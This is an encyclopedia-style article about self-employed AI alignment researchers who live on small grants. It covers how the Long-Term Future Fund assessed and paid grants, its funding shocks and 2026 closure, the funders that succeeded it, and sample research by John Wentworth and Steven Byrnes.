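# Independent alignment researchers working on small grants without supervision

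## Who counts as an independent alignment researcher?

An independent alignment researcher is self-employed and works on the safety of advanced AI without direction from an employer, university or supervisor. These researchers typically live on small grants to individuals, usually tens of thousands of dollars, which cover living costs for a few months to a year. The arrangement became established in the late 2010s. Its best-known funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that supported work on preventing human extinction and comparable catastrophes and announced its closure in 2026.

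AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. The British government's AI Security Institute describes it as asking how AI can act on human intent without harmful side effects and stay under human control. The problem exists because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and a system that scores well in training may have learned something other than what they meant to teach. Some researchers work on theory, for instance trying to define mathematically what it means for a system to have a goal. Others run experiments on working models, or study a model's internal computations to find out how it reaches its outputs. "AI safety" is a wider term that also covers security, misuse and often policy, and most estimates of the field's size cover safety as a whole.

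*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) distinguishes two senses of "independent". In the narrow sense, independent researchers are self-employed, so nobody else decides what they do all day or whether it is worth doing. In the broader sense, they also have no ready-made agenda to follow, and must work out which problems matter, which tools might solve them and what a useful result would look like. Someone who takes direction from an established researcher may be self-employed for tax purposes and still not be independent in the broader sense. John Wentworth, a former data scientist who became one of the best-known independent alignment researchers, was independent in both senses. At 29 he expected to make about $90,000 that year, chose his own problems and published most of his work online.

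Doctoral students don't count as independent researchers, whoever funds them, because they have a supervisor, an experienced researcher with a standing duty to direct and assess their work. The largest of the 27 grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report (2021) was $250,000 for Amon Elders to take a doctorate focused on AI safety. Elders had the same funder as the independent researchers in that round, but was going to work with a professor, Michael Osborne. Employees don't count either, because they have a manager and work within an organisation's research programme, however loose.

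Fellows on mentored programmes are harder to classify. The best-known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which in 2022 paired junior researchers with seven established ones, including Wentworth, for eight weeks in a shared office in Berkeley. Mentors advise by agreement, usually for a limited period and without authority over the work. But they tell fellows which problems are worth their time, and fellows often work on one of the mentor's own problems.

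Some independent researchers have mentors. Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, received $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2021 for a year of independent alignment research. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was giving him about an hour a week of informal advice, which Shimi was free to ignore. Adam Gleave, who assessed the application for the LTFF, counted that hour in Shimi's favour because it provided some accountability.

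AI companies use "independent" in yet another sense, to mean outside the companies. OpenAI announced about £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, a funding programme set up by the AI Security Institute, and presented the money as support for independent research. Typical awards are £50,000 to £1 million per project. A university laboratory led by a professor can be independent in this sense, so announcements of new money for "independent alignment research" may have little to do with people working alone.

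### Three groups under one label

Even among self-employed people on small grants, the label "independent alignment researcher" covers very different situations. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the LTFF's report on 327 grants paid between January 2022 and April 2023, shows this range well. Many of those grants went to biosecurity, policy work or events. The alignment grants to individuals went mostly to people who were studying, pursuing a theory of their own, or doing experiments while they looked for a job.

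People who are still studying can receive upskilling grants, which pay for a career change and do not require research results. Chu Chen received $96,000 in November 2022 for a year of upskilling in technical alignment research. A few months earlier, Amrita Nair had received $1,000 for three months to find out whether the work was a good fit. Neither was really a researcher yet. But this stage can be short. In February 2023, Nair received another $5,000 to learn by working on an experiment that Hubinger had proposed.

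Wentworth is the obvious example of someone with a conceptual agenda. In September 2022 the fund gave him $180,000 for a year's work on applications of "natural abstraction", the hypothesis that the concepts people use to describe the world, such as "tree" or "pressure", are natural enough features of it that any capable trained model would come to use similar ones. If that is right, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside a model and use them to specify its goals. Vanessa Kosoy, another theorist, received $100,000 towards two years on a mathematical programme that she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. She was independent in Wentworth's broader sense, although MIRI, a research institute, paid the other half of her stipend.

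Joseph Bloom's case is typical of the experimenters. He received $50,000 in February 2023 for six months' work on decision transformers, which are neural networks of the same general design as language models, trained to choose actions. He had already found "circuits", groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, in a model trained on a simple task, and he wanted to go further. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, thought people generally get more done inside an organisation than alone, and encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organisations. But he thought Bloom would probably not get one because the competition was so stiff, and in that case it seemed "great" to pay him to work independently.

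The groups overlap. Shimi's work was theoretical, but he was also looking for a post and had found the search especially hard during the pandemic. Brian Porter received $60,000 for a year of independent research and upskilling to move from academic philosophy. Others came straight from a mentored programme. Jeremy Gillen received $40,000 to spend six months on research begun at MATS. Caleb Parikh, another of the fund's assessors, noted in the report by Bergal and colleagues that MATS offered fewer natural routes into a managed position than an internship would, and that many of its fellows had gone on to LTFF grants for independent projects.

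The distinction matters most for judging results. If Chen or Bloom takes a job at a safety organisation when the money runs out, the grant has served its purpose, but if Wentworth does so and drops his agenda to work on somebody else's, the field has lost the research the grant was funding. Any single figure for how many independent researchers "succeed" or "leave" mixes these cases, and is close to meaningless without a description of who was counted.

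### Why the route appeared

Most sciences have no large group of independent researchers, because newcomers find a supervisor or a job. For much of alignment's short history, both were scarce. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe". He was speaking for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field grew up outside universities. Gleave wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report that only one academic laboratory, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had a critical mass of people working on technical safety. Many doctoral students who cared about the subject ended up in groups working on something else.

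Organisations outside the universities could not absorb them either. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a set of conversations with people trying to bring newcomers into the field, Hubinger thought that no existing organisation could grow quickly and that MIRI's research focus was narrow. JJ Hepburn, who ran an advice service for early-career researchers, suggested asking each of the main organisations why it was not twice its size, and suspected that the reason was not money. Shimi said there was plenty of money for research but too few places to do it, and that founding another place required experienced people, whom the field lacked. An anonymous interviewee pointed to the shortage of researchers who could also manage, as a professor running a laboratory does, and noted that such people take years to develop. The interviewer warned that his sample was not random and that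 he had avoided contacting very senior people, but his interviewees' account matches the funder's. Parikh recalled that when MATS began there were very few openings for junior researchers, and that many of those were informal arrangements that began with a cold email or a meeting at a conference.

For a while, it was easy for individuals to get funding. The LTFF was willing to pay one person directly on the basis of a short application. Wentworth reported in 2021 that he usually had a decision within about a month, and that the fund complained of having too few good projects to support. For someone with an idea and no boss, getting a grant could be simpler than getting hired. Independent research took shape as a route in these years, before the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 as money across the field tightened.

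Lone researchers also needed somewhere to publish. They could use LessWrong, a public discussion site that grew out of an online community interested in rationality, and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is open to newcomers, and neither site requires a university affiliation or makes authors wait months for referees. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must earn the trust of existing members, mainly by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. Transformer reports that, according to the site's moderators, having a job in alignment is not enough. For independent researchers, the posts also serve as a CV. Wentworth advised newcomers to post their ideas and reasoning on LessWrong before applying for money, because a public body of writing was the most likely way for a stranger to convince the fund.

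### How many there are

Nobody has a reliable count of independent alignment researchers, and the closest estimate is now four years old. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at 277, with a range from 99 to 558. He listed organisations and estimated the staff of each, and included a row called "Other" for people outside them. That row was the largest, at 80, with a range from 15 to 150.

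Stephen McAleese first estimated the "Other" row from the number of people posting on the Alignment Forum. After a reader pointed out that several of the most prominent posters worked at organisations already in the table, he looked up everyone who had posted in roughly the previous six months and kept those who belonged to none of the listed organisations. He also merged a separate row for independent researchers into "Other". The 80 therefore includes Wentworth, but also fellows on mentored programmes and master's and doctoral students. It leaves out anyone who had not posted on the forum, which must exclude a good share of the people on upskilling grants, since they had little to post and the forum is hard to join. It may also include people who posted once and spent most of their time on something else.

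His later count, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, is much better known but less useful for this purpose. McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 people do technical safety work and 500 do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, or 1,100 in all. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published output to make what he called an intuitive guess of the number of people at each. The technical table has 67 active entries and no "Other" row. Only two entries are individuals listed by name: Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a university professor.

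One reader objected on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that the figure counted only people at AI safety organisations and missed many others, especially in universities. McAleese agreed, and said he might add an "other" category. The omission also distorts the apparent growth of the field. His headline figures for technical work double, from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Removing the 80 from the earlier total, so that both figures cover only organisations, makes the increase about 200 to about 600. Even that comparison is rough, because the newer list also includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the older one.

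The other often-cited estimate comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* gives around 400 working directly on reducing catastrophic risk from AI in early 2023, with a range from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them were in technical research, but this division by kind of work does not separate the self-employed from the employed.

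Grant records give a lower bound for the same period. By a rough tally, more than forty of the LTFF grants that Bergal and colleagues list paid one person or a very small team to study or research alignment for three months or longer. Some of these grantees had mentors, a few received more than one grant, and they did not all work at the same time. The list also leaves out people who were paid by other funders or lived on savings. A few dozen at any one time in 2022 and 2023 is a safe guess, and a hundred is possible. There is no basis for a 2026 estimate, because the field has grown several times over but the main funder of lone researchers has announced its closure.

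A better survey would still have to decide whether to count people like Alex Altair as independent. In February 2023 he received $8,000 from the LTFF to develop a theory of optimisation, and a count of organisations would have missed him. Transformer later called him an independent researcher in a sentence that also described him vetting applicants for his new team, Dovetail. McAleese's 2025 table lists Dovetail Research as an organisation with five staff.

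## How does a small grant to one researcher work?

Alex Altair's $8,000 grant worked much like the other LTFF grants described so far. A researcher sent in a short application, a part-time fund manager assessed it, and the fund paid a stipend to the researcher as a private individual. The LTFF is now closing. For years its managers explained their decisions in public, often at length, and some of them are helping to decide who gets money from its successors.

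### What an applicant had to show

Filling in the form was the easy part. Wentworth, in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, put it at about a day's attention per application. The hard part was persuading the managers that the plan made sense. He passed on a rough model of how to do this from Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Someone who wanted money for alignment research usually needed one of these:

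- an application that showed, without outside support, that its author understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy, which was rare;
- a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted, which in practice meant an established alignment researcher;
- public writing that showed the same understanding, such as posts and comments on LessWrong.

Wentworth told applicants to test whether they had a real strategy by asking themselves what the most important problems in the field were and how they were going to solve them. He took the exercise from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to annoy colleagues at Bell Labs with similar questions. Wentworth thought the most common mistake among newcomers was having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment were or how their work would help with them. He guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers got funded. He had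 received several LTFF grants and knew some of the managers, but he warned that nobody at the fund had endorsed his account.

Applicants did not need to share the managers' opinions or sound like academics. Wentworth thought a plausible path to usefulness mattered more than taking the right side in the field's arguments. Habryka wished people would "just pretend they're writing me an email" about their plans.

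Wentworth left his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few different things, and got his first grant in late 2019. He thought that someone with his background who was sure from the start that they wanted to work in the field might need only a few months.

### Who decided

The people who assessed grants for the LTFF spent most of their time doing the kind of work it paid for. In mid-2023 it had four permanent managers and five guest managers. The chair, Asya Bergal, worked at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a large foundation that supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. One manager usually took charge of each application.

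References could settle a doubtful case. Four people who had worked together at MATS asked for money to extend a published method for finding out what a language model internally represents as true. Thomas Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it worked, and how likely the team was to make it work. He expected only a modest benefit, found the team's ideas reasonable but not amazing, and noted that none of the four had an established research record. But Wentworth and Colin Burns, who had led the original work, gave strong references, and the fund paid $167,480.

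A fund manager sometimes relied on other people's judgement over his own. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report (2019), Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, then a doctoral student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka admired how Turner worked but thought the research direction was very unlikely to get far. He wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or not one of that size, without the support of researchers he trusted.

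A system like this favours applicants who already know the grantmakers, because an equally good stranger has had no conversations with them that they can draw on. In the same round, Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers who were trying to clarify basic concepts in AI safety, partly because he learned a lot about the subject whenever he talked with each of them. One of the three, Anand Srinivasan, had founded a software company with him. Zhu disclosed the connection and said that researchers at MIRI would assess the work of all three.

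Richard Möhn was closer to that position. He was a software developer in Kagoshima, Japan, with a bachelor's degree and nine months of funding from Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. When that ran out, the LTFF and another fund both turned him down. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he blamed the rejections partly on his results and partly on his failure to build good enough relationships with people who could have vouched for him. He rarely met such people by chance because he lived far from the research hubs.

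Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund accepted 50% of the applications it assessed in full. Including "desk rejections", which are applications a manager turns down at first sight, the rate was 37.4%. These figures imply that about a quarter of applications were desk rejections. The median wait for a reply was 29 days.

An applicant's chance of receiving money was probably lower than 37.4%. Bergal and colleagues reported averages of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or roughly 1,190 over the sixteen months. The 327 grants paid are about 28% of that total. Pending or withdrawn applications may explain the difference between 28% and 37.4%.

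### How much the fund paid

The manager started from the amount the applicant asked for and compared it with 70% of the applicant's estimated pay for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live. If the two figures were close, the fund granted the request. Otherwise the manager might adjust it, but was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so people who asked for too little could easily end up underpaid. The chair and the director of EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, then reviewed the amount.

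Habryka defended the 70% figure as a compromise. He argued that much lower pay would send good people into industry, while higher pay would attract "grifters" who hoped to get away with little work because nobody supervised them. He also thought self-employed people should earn 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

These two rules of thumb conflict. Under the 70% rule, someone who could earn $150,000 in industry gets a grant of $105,000. If a self-employed person needs 20% to 40% more than an employee to be as well off, that grant is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500. The real pay cut is then about 42% to 50%, rather than 30%.

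One reader asked why the fund did not use academic salaries as its benchmark. Someone replied in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) that much of professors' compensation is prestige and tenure, which the LTFF could not offer. That answer works well for professors but less well for postdoctoral researchers on short contracts, who have little prestige or tenure and are much more like the typical grantee.

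Stipends varied widely. For six months of alignment study or research, Iván Godoy, who planned to start a group in Buenos Aires, received $6,000, while Gergely Szucs received $70,000. Luca De Leo received $14,000 for a year, in the same period that Wentworth received $180,000. Differences in location and experience probably explain most of this range.

### Payment, reporting and renewal

In 2019, grants recommended by the fund's managers needed approval from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity behind the fund. CEA declined a $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee, who wanted to work on preventing burnout, because her request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. She revised it and the managers recommended it again, but CEA judged it to be outside the fund's scope. A private donor paid instead.

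Others had to wait for their money. In April 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for Turner to do a year of full-time research, but it had not paid him when it wrote its report in July or later. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, the managers promised answers by 31 March to people who applied by 15 February, and most of the money by the end of April. Someone who applied on the last day could therefore expect to wait about ten weeks for a first payment if everything went to plan.

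Grantees had a lot of freedom in how they used the money. Habryka wrote in 2019 that they should spend it on the project in their application "in some fashion", and that the only other conditions were CEA's legal ones. The fund's public reports mostly gave managers' reasons for recommending grants, with occasional updates on the results. From 2021 grantees could decline a public write-up, and 52 of them, who received $1.41 million in total, did so in 2022 and early 2023.

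The main check on the work came when the grant ran out and the researcher asked for more money. A guest manager said in 2023 that the fund was often keen to give people about six months to try alignment research, then continue supporting them if they seemed to be doing well. For example, Joe Collman received $35,000 in his third grant in under two years (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). He was working on AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Adam Gleave, who assessed the application, credited him with finding a new problem in the scheme. But Gleave usually wanted to see a clear record of finished projects after several years of funding, and Collman had little of one. Gleave gave him the benefit of the doubt because the problems were risky, and wrote that he would give more weight to concrete output next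 time.

Each renewal was a new decision, and a grantee who was turned down lost their income.

### What the recipient pays for

The LTFF expected full-time work but provided no health insurance, office or administrative help. Möhn settled on $5,000 a month, which he said sounds like a lot to a student and not much to a software developer. That had to cover his social insurance, the time he took off to do his accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without funding.

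The budget below applies his figure to a six-month grant. The deductions are illustrative assumptions, since tax and insurance vary widely between countries.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six months at $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Income tax and social insurance, at 25% | −$7,500 |
| Travel, equipment and accountancy | −$1,500 |
| Left to live on | $21,000 |
| Per month, if the next grant starts at once | $3,500 |
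| Per month, if the next grant starts three months late | $2,333 |

The gap between grants hurts a researcher more than the deductions for tax and insurance. To be safe for three months, a researcher has to save a third of what is left after costs, starting in the first month, before knowing whether the next application will succeed. Möhn, for example, had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. At $5,000 a month, he received $45,000, or about $3,500 a month before tax over the thirteen months. After the two rejections, he had to give up a place at AI Safety Camp in Toronto, a programme in which small teams work on a research project, because he had no money to live on from March to May.

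Looking for funding also takes time away from research. A researcher wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that leaving MIRI and then applying for grants and jobs had taken up much of their research time in the first half of the year. After a month without work, the researcher set up a page on Patreon, a website where people make regular payments to support work they like. The researcher preferred small payments from many people to repeatedly justifying the work in grant applications, but did not expect Patreon to become the main source of income.

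### The fund's size

The LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million from 2017 to its closure. The table gives the mean grant size in the reports that state both a total and a count.

| Period | Grants | Total | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | 21 | $875,150 | $41,700 |
| July 2021 report | 18 | $982,469 | $54,600 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,200 |
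| 2017 to closure | over 820 | just under $35 million | about $42,000 |

For 2022 and early 2023, the table uses the amount the fund paid out. Bergal and colleagues also reported a recommended amount of $13.0 million and a headline total of $12.6 million. Using either figure would raise the mean by at most a few thousand dollars.

These means overstate what an individual typically received, because they include grants to organisations. In 2019 the fund gave a total of $250,000 to MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality (which runs workshops on reasoning) and Ought (a nonprofit applying alignment ideas to practical tools). Without those grants, the mean for the round falls to $34,700. In the 2021 report, a forecasting tournament and the new Centre for the Governance of AI received a total of $377,000, and the other sixteen grants averaged about $37,800.

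The median is more informative. By a rough tally, about half of the grants that Bergal and colleagues listed individually were for less than $20,000. Many of these paid for a course, a computer or a trip to a conference, and one gave a student $745 to take part in a summer programme. People living on a grant for six months or more usually received more than the median.

The LTFF made about two fifths of all its grants in the sixteen months to April 2023, while applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. It then shrank. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers from mid-2026, puts the LTFF at around $3 million a year, compared with about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023. The bulletin's figure is a guess, because the fund had not published a payout report in a long time. The acceptance rates for 2022 and early 2023 are therefore a poor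 guide to an applicant's chances in later years.

### Shocks to the money

The Long-Term Future Fund, which its grantees depend on, itself depended on a few large donors. In their December 2021 report, the fund's managers already expected that small donations would not be enough and they would have to rely mainly on larger funders.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major donors to the same causes, collapsed in November 2022, and money became scarcer for everyone working on those causes. The LTFF raised its bar to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022, but it was still short of money. At the start of July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending, and it paused roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar until it received more donations.

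Applying elsewhere was not much help because the whole field was short of money. Lightspeed Grants, a funder that opened that summer, received about 600 requests totaling around $150 million. One of its evaluators thought $15 million to $20 million of this met the standard he had used for the LTFF, and he expected to give out $5 million to $10 million. Habryka wondered whether to pay grantees substantially less and accept the loss of talent, so that the fund could cope better with the next shock, but he had not decided.

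The LTFF later published a list of disguised cases that it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, to show donors what more money would buy. In one, an applicant wanted $60,000 for six months of independent research on how language models represent past and future, as part of work on detecting deception. The applicant had published at major machine-learning venues and expanded a volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. In another, three people who had published in peer-reviewed venues wanted $65,000 to build a test of how strongly language models pursue goals. In a third, someone with a full-time job in industry asked for $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs.

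In 2022 the fund paid $96,000 for a year of study. By the time of this list, people with publications and their own projects were borderline cases. The exact cutoff is unclear from the list because the fund altered the details and did not say which cases it had accepted, as one reader complained.

In the winter of 2024–25, the LTFF's application page stated that the fund could not make grants ending after 31 August 2025. An applicant in the first round of 2025, whose money would arrive at the end of April, could therefore have received a grant of four months at most. Applicants had to plan around this limit for a couple of months. When one asked whether people would have to return unspent money at the end of August, a manager replied that the fund had just managed to lift the restriction and that nobody with an active project would have to return a balance. Another reader asked what had caused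 the restriction, but nobody from the fund gave a reason in that discussion.

### Why the LTFF closed

In 2026 the managers decided to step back and close the fund instead of handing it to others. Caleb Parikh, who led it by then, gave several reasons but said his colleagues might not agree with all of them.

One was that Parikh and the other managers wanted to get on with their other work. Small grants require someone to work through many applications, which Parikh thought needed full-time staff. But he also thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop deep views about the field, which is why the LTFF had used part-time managers.

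Paying individuals was also a legal burden. Most of the fund's grants caused CEA no difficulty, but a meaningful share of the ones Parikh was most excited about did, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of CEA's time and exposed it to legal or reputational risk. Over the years, Parikh noticed that he was choosing which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's limits were reasonable, but he did not want to keep working within them.

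A charity has to show that its money serves a charitable purpose, which is difficult with grants to individuals because a year's living costs for someone who wants to change career look a lot like a private benefit. At its lawyers' request, the LTFF included a note on upskilling grants in its 2023 report, explaining that the fund existed partly to encourage qualified people to think about global catastrophic risks.

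Parikh also thought the LTFF had become less necessary. Few others made grants in AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 several funders ran large programmes, including some for career changers. He did not want to pass on the name, because the fund's reputation depended on the judgement of particular people. The managers decided to direct up to three quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to a new fund at CEA.

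### Who pays individuals now

That new fund, the Transformative AI Fund, is the LTFF's most direct successor. Individuals can apply at any time without an introduction. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time, which is meant to solve the capacity problem, and Parikh advises him. The fund expects most grants to be below $150,000. It started with about $1 million, enough for only around two dozen grants of the LTFF's average size, though it is trying to raise more. It has promised its first quarterly report, with figures on its performance, before the end of 2026.

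The new fund has different priorities. It was founded on the argument that people who have grown rich on AI are about to give the field large sums, and that the field lacks organisations able to spend the money. It also points out that many fellowships, courses and upskilling grants already exist. Someone who wants to start an organisation fits this plan better than someone who wants to spend a year alone on a theory, although both may apply.

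Lightcone Commons, run by Habryka's organisation, instead pools applications for many funders at once. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and the LTFF put in about $2 million. Evaluators recommend projects in order of priority, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how far. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one funder is giving $10 million and another $5 million, and both want to pay a researcher's $60,000 stipend, they pay $40,000 and $20,000. Habryka and Parikh are both evaluators, so some applicants will meet familiar judges.

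According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, the application form has four parts, covering the applicant's work, their plans for the money, the people involved, and logistics. The platform checks whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if so, acts as fiscal sponsor, meaning that a charity receives the donation and passes it on. People in Russia and India will probably get nothing, because the organisers have found it nearly impossible to send money there. By default, all the funders and evaluators on the platform can see an application, and they may show it to others.

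A lone researcher may have to wait months for money from Lightcone Commons. Applications for its first round, which has now been decided, closed on 23 August 2026. Recommendations were due by 23 October, and funders then had two months to pay. Someone who applied a day late would get an answer around 23 January 2027 and might not get any money until late March, seven months after applying. To help people who can't wait, funders can give selected grantors a budget to spend immediately, and the grantor is repaid if the next round backs the project. Funders have full discretion over how much individuals get, and individuals compete with organisations for the same money in each round.

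Manifund's grants are closest in size to the LTFF's. Applications on the platform are public, and some of its grantors can decide on their own within days. According to the funder bulletin, it made 234 grants in 2025, totaling about $6 million and averaging roughly $26,000. BlueDot Impact, a charity that trains people in AI safety, began making quick grants to individuals and new projects in 2026 and plans to spend about $4 million this year.

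Other programmes are harder to get into. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, supports independent researchers and academics, but only people nominated by established experts are eligible, according to its *Grantmaking* page. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grant competition that covers a much wider range of subjects. Its organiser reported 654 applications and 42 awards, a success rate of 6%, in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

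Coefficient Giving has by far the most money, but it mostly makes large grants. The bulletin lists 226 AI safety grants worth $400 million in 2025, an average of about $1.8 million. The foundation usually finds its grantees through its own research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that it expects to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026, and that it closed an open call for proposals to give staff more time to seek out people who could fill particular gaps. Closing the call makes sense for a foundation that is short of staff. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. But researchers whom nobody has noticed now have one fewer place to apply.

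More money may be coming. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next wave of donations depended on AI companies selling shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November. These donations would tie the field's income to the success of the companies it studies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked a few people how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that much of the wealth of Tallinn and of Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also depends on AI.

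## When does research without a supervisor make sense?

Paying someone to work alone for a year makes sense only if they can do useful research without a supervisor. Wentworth argued in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that some people can, and that in alignment the lack of a supervisor may even help.

### The argument for independence

Wentworth started from the view that alignment is "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have no shared methods, problems or standards of success. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. In 2021, alignment researchers were trying to solve a problem that had mostly not happened yet, in technology that nobody had invented. Wentworth thought they lacked the right concepts as well as the answers. If so, the field badly needs new framings, by which he meant new accounts of what the key problems are and which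 tools might solve them. People working within an existing agenda are badly placed to supply these because they adopted its framing when they took the job, whereas independent researchers have made no such commitment.

Independent researchers are free to look for a new framing, but they may not find one. Wentworth passed on Shimi's warning that most people who set out in an untried direction end up going where everybody else has gone. Wentworth's remedy was to use knowledge that others in the field lack, and he drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. Someone who knows programming and some machine learning, like most of the field, should expect that others have already had the same idea.

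Wentworth also conceded that alignment researchers have the burden of explaining their framing, their tools, the results they expect and the intuitions behind all of these to people who share few of their assumptions. He thought this put them in the same position as writers on optics before Newton. Kuhn wrote that each of those writers "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations", and that they aimed much of their work at rival schools. Wentworth thought this explaining was good for the field, because it might eventually produce a shared paradigm. Researchers also have to do it because nobody will fund or comment on work they can't follow.

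His advice to start from the field's most important problems fits this argument. Employees can leave it to a manager to decide why their work matters, but a self-employed researcher who has no view on this is left without a research agenda.

One reader of his post thought the whole approach was mistaken. They argued that researchers should try to turn alignment into an ordinary academic field, with concrete problems and measurable quality, and that too much independent work would leave it stuck at research agendas. They added that intuitions take longer to develop alone, and suggested finding a good supervisor in a neighbouring subject who would tolerate an interest in safety.

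Wentworth's argument also depended on how much money was available. He and Hubinger once compared how they would judge grant applications, and they expected to rank them very differently but agree on which ones deserved any money. Wentworth's reason was that funders had enough money at the time to back plausible views, even ones he thought were probably wrong. This is hits-based grantmaking, or funding many risky projects and expecting a few large successes to justify the rest. When a fund has to turn down applications that meet its standard, as the LTFF did in 2023, the ranking matters too, and two experts with different views would fund different people.

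### Byrnes's route

Wentworth didn't think applicants strictly needed a clear account of the main problems to get a grant, and Steven Byrnes is a good example of someone who entered the field another way. Byrnes, a physicist in Boston, took up alignment as a hobby around 2019, while he had a full-time job and children. He aimed to become good enough to leave helpful comments on other people's posts. He wrote an introductory talk, gave it once, and tried and failed to give it again. His first original ideas turned out to be bad.

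Steven Byrnes blogged about different ideas for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund. He wanted to work independently because he could not join an organisation without moving to another city. The fund rejected him and told him exactly what was missing, but he had too little free time to follow the advice quickly. Meanwhile, his application was passed around, and a few months later another funder made him an offer. He said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* that he went full-time in 2021. The Astera Institute, a Californian foundation, hired him the following year, and he still does mostly independent reading and research there.

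Byrnes kept his job until he had the grant, so he lost time but no income from the rejection. Wentworth left his job about a year before his first grant. Byrnes's route is slower and suits people who can keep up a demanding hobby for years, though he found it exhausting.

### What Byrnes and Wentworth have produced

By May 2022 Byrnes had written a fifteen-part introduction to the safety of brain-like AI. He starts from the possibility that someone will work out the brain's algorithms and run them on computer chips, producing a system that can do whatever people can do. He divides the brain into two parts. The larger, more than 90% of its volume in humans, starts out knowing very little and learns during a person's lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains built-in reflexes and drives, such as the ones that make pain unpleasant and make food pleasant to a hungry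 person.

In place of those drives, programmers building a brain-like AI would have to write a reward function, the code that scores outcomes while the system learns. Byrnes studies how the human drives give rise to compassion and respect for norms, as a starting point for deciding what the code should be. He considers this an open problem. Candidates that look good at first turn out to have bad consequences.

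His project rests on the minority view that today's large general-purpose models will stop improving before they become very dangerous. He admits he may be wrong and doesn't want to draw people away from working on those models. If he is wrong, much of his work is about a future that won't happen. Companies building the models have little reason to fund such work, so Wentworth's argument is strongest for projects like this.

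Wentworth has spent much of his time trying to make the natural abstraction hypothesis precise. His main result so far is the idea of a natural latent, which *Natural Latents* (2025) sets out mathematically. Take two parts of the world, X and Y, and a variable L that summarises something about them. L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** someone who knows L learns nothing more about Y by looking at X.
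- **Redundancy:** someone can work out L from X alone, and also from Y alone.

Suppose X and Y are the states of a gas in a sealed box at two well-separated times. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion until an observer can predict almost nothing about the later state from the earlier one, except through conserved quantities such as the total energy. An observer can calculate the energy from either state. Once they know the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, the other details of the earlier state don't help them predict the later one. Together, these quantities therefore meet both conditions.

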